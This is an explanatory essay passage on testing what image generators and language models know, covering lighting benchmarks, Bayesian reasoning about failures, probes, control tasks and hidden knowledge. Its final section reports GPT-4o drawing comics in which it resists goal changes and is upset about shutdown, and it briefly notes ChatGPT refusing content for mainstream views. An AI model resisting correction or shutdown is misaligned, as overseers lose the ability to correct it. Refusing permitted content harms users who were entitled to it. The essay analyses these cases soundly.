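Other researchers had already extracted depth and surface directions from generators of the same period. Sarkar and colleagues concluded that generators couldn't fully turn such "understanding" into accurate geometry, since correct shadows require precise coordination between distant parts of a picture. They speculated that fixing this would take a new kind of network, not just more data.

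The best current models do much better on at least some tests of light. Küchler, Feiden and colleagues (2026), in *Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?*, photographed rooms with a lamp switched on and off to make 1,000 pairs of pictures. They then had six image-editing models switch the lamp on or off in one picture from each pair. The best results, from Nano Banana Pro, were very close to the real photographs. All the models made more mistakes where the lamp lit the room only weakly.

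Another test gave a less favourable result. Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues (2026), in *Shedding Light*, asked 16 models from the past four years to add grey balls to photographs of rooms, then worked out the direction of the light from the shading on the balls. Newer models were no more accurate than older ones. The models tended to light the balls from the front, and errors grew as the real light came from further to the side, higher up or lower down.

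Küchler and colleagues show the model exactly where the lamp is, while a model that adds a ball has to infer the light's direction from the rest of the scene. Most of the models also adjusted the shading to the ball's place in the room, so the preference for frontal light looks more like a default used when the evidence is weak than like ignorance of how light works.

Both tests start from a real photograph, so they don't measure whether a generator can build a consistent scene from scratch. The evidence on that is patchier. *ControlVP* (2025) reports that in pictures from models such as Stable Diffusion, parallel lines still often fail to meet where they should, especially on buildings. *GenOlympiad* (2026) includes a prompt for a street where only the front half of a bicycle is in view, but a puddle reflects the whole bicycle and its rider. ByteDance's Seedream drew this correctly, but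 GPT-Image-2 didn't.

One picture is little evidence about Seedream in general, but it shows that at least one current generator can do the task. Someone who had seen only GPT-Image-2's attempt could easily have concluded that none could. Companies disclose little about the designs of their best models, so it is hard to tell whether the improvement since 2023 needed a new kind of network, as Sarkar and colleagues expected.

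### Why success and failure count differently

Let $s$ be the probability that a generator draws a fact correctly if it has learned it, and $g$ the probability that it gets the fact right by luck if it hasn't. Bayes' rule then gives the weight of each outcome:

$$\text{correct picture: } \frac{s}{g}\ \text{ in favour of knowledge}\qquad\text{wrong picture: } \frac{1-g}{1-s}\ \text{ in favour of its absence}$$

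Take a jersey with a number between 0 and 99, so that $g$ is 0.01, and suppose that the generator draws half of the numbers it has learned correctly. A correct picture multiplies the odds that it has learned the number by 50. A wrong picture multiplies the odds that it hasn't by only 0.99/0.5, or about 2. Success counts for much more here because the number is hard to guess but easy to get wrong. (The correct number could still have come from a copied picture or a web search, which the formula ignores.)

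But a wrong picture is stronger evidence than a correct one when the right answer is easy to guess and a generator that knows it usually draws it correctly. A shadow can fall to the left or the right of a bathtub, so $g$ is 0.5. If a generator that has learned how shadows fall gets the side right 90% of the time, a correct picture multiplies the odds that the generator has this knowledge by only 1.8, while a wrong one multiplies the odds that it doesn't by 5. Some failures are therefore informative, and how informative they are depends on how often a generator with the knowledge would fail anyway.

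Making more pictures from the same prompt helps less than one might expect. Suppose that for 40% of the facts a generator has learned, a given prompt never calls up the fact, however many pictures one makes. For the other 60%, half of the pictures are correct. Ignoring lucky guesses, the probability that a generator with the knowledge draws $n$ wrong pictures in a row is

$$0.4+0.6\times 0.5^{n}$$

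If the generator has the knowledge, the probability of ten wrong pictures is still about 0.4. Ten wrong pictures therefore raise the odds that it lacks the knowledge by a factor of only 2.5, and a thousand more would hardly change that. Three different methods that each miss 40% of what the generator has learned would give much stronger evidence. If their failures were independent, all three would miss a learned fact only 6.4% of the time, so three failures would raise the odds that the knowledge is absent about sixteenfold. In practice the gain will often be smaller because the failures share a cause.

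The most useful methods are those that remove a specific explanation for the wrong picture. For the mascot, researchers could do the following:

- *Check the drawing.* Show the generator a photograph of the mascot and ask for it in a new setting. If it still draws the mascot badly, its earlier failure is weak evidence of missing knowledge.
- *Check comparable facts.* Ask for 20 mascots that were certainly common in the training images. If the generator draws 19 of them correctly, then $s$ is high and a failure on the Expo mascot means much more.
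- *Change the cues.* Use the mascot's name in Japanese as well as English, or show half of the mascot and ask the generator to complete it.
- *Undo the tuning.* Give the same prompts to the version of the model from before the final tuning, if the developer has released it.
- *Avoid drawing altogether.* Measure whether the generator removes noise better from a true picture of the mascot than from one with, say, the colours swapped.

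*Where Did the Light Come From?* (2026) uses two comparable tasks to test vision-language models, which read images rather than draw them. Each model first reports the direction of a visible shadow, then has to infer the direction from the rest of the scene after the researchers have removed the shadow. If a model can't read a visible shadow, its failure to infer a removed one is weak evidence of what it has learned about light.

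Light retraining, as in the badge experiment, offers another test. If teaching a generator to connect some mascots with their names made it draw other mascots correctly, it must have learned those designs earlier. If the other mascots didn't improve, it would be more likely that the generator had never learned them, though SenseNova-U1's jersey numbers show that such training can fail to bring out what a model has learned.

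When the training set is public, researchers can search it for the mascot. If it contains no picture or description of the mascot, and no other part of the system learned about the mascot elsewhere, the generator can't have learned the design. If the search does find pictures, the other explanations for the wrong drawing become worth testing, though the generator may still not have learned the design, because a network doesn't learn everything in its training data.

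## How reading knowledge from language models compares

Researchers began testing language models for knowledge well before they tested image generators. With a language model, they ask it a question, measure how it scores a list of candidate answers, or train a probe on its activations. Each method has a counterpart for image generators, but researchers know more about how the methods go wrong with language models, because facts in words are easier to check than pictures.

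The three methods can disagree about a single fact. Gekhman and colleagues, who define knowledge by whether a model ranks right answers above wrong ones, tried all three on the question of which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. When Google's Gemma 2 answered the question directly, its most probable answer was BMW. When asked whether each candidate answer was correct, it gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, 0.98. A probe on its activations ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all four wrong ones.

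### Filling in the blank

An early and influential test, LAMA, consisted of sentences with a missing word, such as "Dante was born in ___". In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) counted a model as knowing a fact if it predicted the missing word. The best model they tested, Google's BERT-large, got 32.3% right on average across 41 kinds of fact from the database Wikidata. The right word was among its top ten guesses about 60% of the time.

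Petroni and colleagues argued that such scores are a lower bound, because a model that fails with one wording might succeed with another. But some correct answers may be defaults that the model gives to every question of the same kind. The team also calculated the best score a model could get from defaults alone. For relations that link many subjects to many objects, that score was 22.0%, and BERT-large scored only slightly higher, at 24.3%. For one-to-one relations, such as countries and their capitals, BERT-large scored 74.5%, while defaults would have scored less than 2%. The second result is much better evidence of knowledge, because defaults explain so little of it. Similarly, a picture of snow in Toronto is weak evidence of knowledge about Toronto if the generator draws snow whenever a prompt mentions January.

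BERT could also get answers right by using cues in the wording, according to *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review of this research. For example, a model might guess that someone with an Italian-sounding name was born in Italy.

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, made small changes to the LAMA sentences. BERT-large completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". When they put "Talk?" in front of "Birds can ___", it answered "talk". They then put a plausible wrong answer in front of questions that BERT-large had answered correctly. In most groups of questions, accuracy fell by about 60 percentage points or more. By Harding and Sharadin's standard, BERT-large should have changed its answer when a sentence was negated and kept it when irrelevant words were added.

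### What a probe can learn by itself

Probing avoids some of these problems with wording, but a probe can learn a task that the model never learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much this matters. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so that "dog" might count as an adverb in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

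A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

The linear probe's selectivity was 26.0 points and the other probe's was 4.5, although they were equally good at the real task. Selectivity can also change which layer of a network looks most informative. Linear probes did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but were more selective on the second.

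Other researchers accepted the need for a baseline but disputed this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task rewards pure memorising, because it gives "love" the same label everywhere, while in real sentences the word can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the correct labels can be described using the activations. Control tasks are still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, presents them as a baseline for judging probes.

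Researchers now adapt the controls to test for the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes could have scored well by detecting how far along a model was in its written reasoning. For the controls, the researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. The real probes beat the controls by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

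Probes for depth in pictures could use a similar shortcut. The sky is always far away and the floor at the bottom of a photograph is usually near, so a probe might identify what each patch shows and learn its usual distance. A control task would assign each kind of thing a random distance, such as two metres for every patch of sky. If a probe learned these distances as well as the real ones, its success with real depth would reveal little about geometry. Shuffling the labels, as Kneifl and colleagues did in their study of video generators, is a weaker test because it leaves no pattern for a probe to learn.

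### The search for truth in the activations

Some researchers hoped to find a more general signal, one that marks whether a language model takes a statement to be true. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues looked for it without telling the probe which statements were true. As *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) explains, they relied on the logical relation between a statement and its negation. Let $p^+$ be the probe's score for "Paris is in France" and $p^-$ its score for "Paris is not in France". Training makes this quantity as small as possible over many such pairs:

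$$(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The squared sum pushes the two scores to add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The minimum stops the probe from giving both a score of 0.5. If the resulting probe separates true statements from false ones, it can't have learned to do so from labels.

But besides truth, this formula fits any property that one sentence in each pair has and the other lacks, such as being what most people would say. Probes trained with labels have a related problem with "not", which Levinstein and Herrmann found. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) quotes one explanation, that such probes may detect "other features that correlate with truth on their training data".

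*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) shows where this happens in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. The researchers trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind, but between layers 4 and 10 they ranked nearly all the negated statements the wrong way round. A natural explanation is that these early layers encode whether the city and the country belong together, which coincides with truth until a "not" reverses it. The problem disappeared in the middle layers, so the network had apparently combined the association with the "not" by then.

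The signal for truth also differs between tasks. Poulis and colleagues found that it appears later in the network for arithmetic than for simple facts, and that probes trained on simple facts work poorly on harder tasks. *Correctness Is a Direction* reports that the directions probes find for different tasks are nearly at right angles. On medical questions, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) confirms that negation and changes in source material cause probes to fail, but finds that switching between formal and informal language does little harm. The evidence therefore suggests that there are several partial signals of truth rather than one universal signal.

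A probe for the direction of light in a picture could have the same flaw as the early-layer probes. It might detect which side the window is on, which works when daylight comes through the window but may fail when the shutters are closed and a lamp lights the room.

### Right answers that never come out

Gekhman and colleagues avoided the need for a universal signal by comparing answers to the same question. They used roughly 1,700 questions about people's spouses, products' makers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. Three open models, each with seven to nine billion weights, answered every question 1,000 times, and a judge model marked the answers. For 64% of the questions, the correct answer from the database wasn't among them, so the researchers added it.

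They then compared a linear probe with the best of three scores computed from the model's output probabilities. The probe's knowledge score was higher in every test, by a relative average of 40%. The average gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. Asking a model to verify each answer always ranked answers better than using the probability that it would produce them. In Llama, verification revealed most of the knowledge that the probe did.

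In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's answers were wrong. In 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong one once the researchers added it. That share falls to 7.2% if we count only the questions where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1%.

Luck can't explain this. Judging by the published counts, the models gave roughly 200 different answers to each question about a spouse, so a probe that ranked answers at random would put the right one first about once in 200 questions.

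This hidden knowledge is hard to use. Taking each model's most probable next word gave the right answer 21.2% of the time, and choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer to the samples would have raised it to 32.0%, but that requires already knowing the answer.

### Whether the gap belongs to the model or the probe

The probe in this experiment can't have stored the answers, because Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 other questions and removed overlaps with the test. A linear probe also can't work out on its own whom someone married, so if it picks the right spouse from 200 names, most of the information must come from the language model. But the model has already read the candidate answer by then, and recognising "Volvo Buses" as a good match for "Volvo B58" is easier than producing it, for both models and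 people.

The probe may also have used cues unrelated to the fact. All the correct answers in its training set matched the database's wording exactly, while a model generated the wrong ones at a setting that makes its answers more random. The probe could therefore have partly learned to recognize the style of database entries, and the correct answers that the researchers added to the test came from the same database. A classifier given only the text of the questions and answers would show how much of the gap this explains.

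In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had language models write logical conclusions and trained probes to predict which ones were correct. Ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did.

In a more controlled test, Villuri and colleagues gave a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, and asked whether each followed from its premises. The model answered yes every time, but its score for "yes" usually exceeded its score for "no" by a larger margin when the conclusion was valid. In pairs of one valid and one invalid conclusion, this margin ranked the valid one higher 89% of the time, compared with 96% for a probe. Moving only the cut-off between yes and no raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a version with eight billion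 weights, the probe's advantage over the margin was less than one percentage point. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already visible in the output scores.

A badly placed cut-off can't explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues, though. Their measure only compares answers to the same question, so adding the same amount to every score wouldn't change the result. The two studies more likely differ because one tests logic and the other tests rare facts. A smaller part of the 40% gap may come from ties, which get no credit. In the Volvo example, verification ranked five of eight pairs correctly, and counting its tie as half would raise that to five and a half.

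*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) also bears on whether the knowledge is really in the model. It used a probe to find which of four answers a model recognises as correct. The probe succeeded 70% to 87% of the time across eight models, compared with 25% for guessing. The signal stayed strong when a model concealed an answer it knew. When researchers removed the knowledge by further training, the signal fell to the level seen for facts the model did not know. A probe that relied only on the wording of the answers should not have been affected by this training.

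*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia without using probes. It counts a fact as encoded if the model can supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it in the article, and as known if the model can also answer four questions about it without the passage. Two of the questions reverse the fact, asking, for example, which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club instead of where Oasis played its first gig.

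GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the best models of the time, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% without written reasoning. The scoring rule makes this gap look larger than it is. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes either of two tests, but counts as knowing it only if it passes all four. If a model passed every test 90% of the time, independently, it would be scored as encoding 99% of the facts but knowing only 66%. The tests for one fact are far from independent, so the rule probably explains only part of the difference.

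The reversed questions are better evidence. GPT-5 could recall 83% of its encoded facts when the question followed the order of the article and 74% when the order was reversed. When the questions were multiple choice, none of the 13 models did clearly worse on the reversed ones. Written reasoning also recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the reasoning models had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and far fewer of those they hadn't encoded. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right context may often bring out hidden knowledge. The experiment with invented jerseys is consistent with this, since the models drew the numbers best when the prompt was a caption from their training.

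The gap that Gekhman and colleagues found is partly real, but its size depends on the probe, the score it is compared with and the kind of question. Some researchers don't compare correct answers with wrong ones. *LUMOS* (2026), for instance, measures how much knowledge a model retains by the average score a probe gives to correct answers. A probe that also gave high scores to wrong answers would do just as well on this measure.

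### Words and pictures compared

The table compares the two kinds of model where the differences affect what a test can show.

| | Language models | Image generators |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Often a short answer that a database can supply | Many different pictures can be right, so someone has to write a checklist |
| Grading | Mostly a matter of matching names | A judge model has to inspect objects, directions and labels |
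| Negation | A sentence can deny a fact | A picture can leave something out but can't deny a fact |
| Generality | One sentence can state a rule | One picture shows one case |
| Admitting ignorance | The model can say that it doesn't know | An ordinary picture has no clear way to express doubt |
| Forced detail | An answer can leave out whatever the question doesn't ask about | A picture has to settle most of what is visible |
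| Access to likelihoods | One pass through an open model gives the probability of an answer | Diffusion models need many noise patterns for an estimate |
| Effects of tuning | Changes which answers the model gives and which it refuses | Can also narrow the range of pictures towards what people like |

A researcher can trust a single written answer that a judge model marks correct more than a single picture that it passes. When Gekhman and colleagues checked their judge model by hand, between 91% and 100% of the answers it had marked correct were correct, depending on the kind of question. In *KnowVis*, the benchmark from KlingAI, about 80% of the judge's passes were right.

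Language models can express doubt, but this is only a limited help in inferring what they know. Kassner and Schütze pointed out that LAMA gave models no way to decline a question, so they had to guess when they didn't know the answer, as an image generator does when it makes a picture. Even a model that can express doubt may do so at the wrong times. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model trained on Classical Chinese that was much better at predicting real historical events than invented ones. Yet it expressed uncertainty more often when it knew the answer than when it didn't, because classical texts often use these expressions out of politeness.

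A language model can produce the general rule that shadows fall away from the light, and a researcher can check that sentence at once, but the model may only be repeating a textbook. An image generator can't produce the rule in words, but it has to apply it in every sunlit scene, including scenes that no textbook describes. A series of correct pictures is therefore better evidence that a model can use the rule, though a correct sentence is better evidence that it has learned the rule in words.

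### Drawing through code

Language models can also draw without an image generator, by writing code that produces a picture. MIT CSAIL's *Understanding the visual knowledge of language models* describes a 2024 test of this with models that had learned only from text. The models drew a row of bicycles and a cake shaped like a car. The drawings looked like simple clip art but improved when the researchers asked for revisions. The researchers then trained a computer vision system only on such drawings, and it learned to recognise objects in real photographs.

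Unlike an ordinary image generator, these models can't have learned from pictures, so their knowledge of a bicycle's shape must have come from descriptions and code. They may have learned it from code for drawing bicycles rather than working it out from prose, since the web contains a lot of code for drawing things, often with a comment that names the object. The researchers had no access to the training sets, so they couldn't check.

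Drawing with code requires fewer details than drawing with pixels. A program that draws a bicycle has to give each wheel a position and a size, but it draws no shadow unless the model writes a line for one. A missing shadow is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't know where one would fall. Asking the model to add a shadow would be a better test, and the improvement from revisions shows that a first drawing can leave out much of what a model knows.

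The language models sometimes failed to recognise things that they could draw. SenseNova-U1 similarly drew jersey numbers that it couldn't state, but the language models had to recognise people's versions of the drawings. A model may be able to draw a bicycle its own way but fail to recognise someone else's, much as the versions of Stable Diffusion did better on their own pictures than on one another's.

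### GPT-4o's opinions in pictures

A model's pictures and words can also differ on questions that have no right answer. In a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, researchers reported that GPT-4o was more opinionated in images than in text. The comics it drew about itself tended to show it resisting changes to its goals and being upset about being shut down. Its written answers to similar questions were milder.

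One explanation is that OpenAI had tuned the model's written answers more heavily than its pictures, so the pictures reveal what it really believes. People who discussed the result offered two others. The model may play a different character when it draws, without either character being the real one. Or it may have learned from its training data that comics contain drama, and a comic in which a robot calmly accepts being switched off has little.

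The comparison with hidden knowledge is weak. When ChatGPT drew film posters more accurately than it described them, the real posters showed which version was right. No such check exists for GPT-4o's feelings about being shut down. A probe wouldn't solve this problem, because training one would require examples of the model's real opinions.

Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025), in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, found that ChatGPT leaned politically in both text and images, and that the strength and direction of the lean depended on the theme. Its pictures therefore don't simply reveal political opinions that its text conceals. ChatGPT also repeatedly refused to produce content for some mainstream views. A refusal shows how the company has restricted the system, but it may reveal little about what the model would otherwise have produced.

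Two tests would help separate the explanations for GPT-4o. Researchers could ask it to write a script for a comic about its own shutdown, without drawing it, and to draw comics about a lighthouse keeper who is about to be replaced by a machine. If the scripts were as defiant as the drawings, the cause would be the comic form and not the switch to pictures. If the lighthouse keeper protested just as much, the drawings would be poor evidence of any opinion GPT-4o has about itself.
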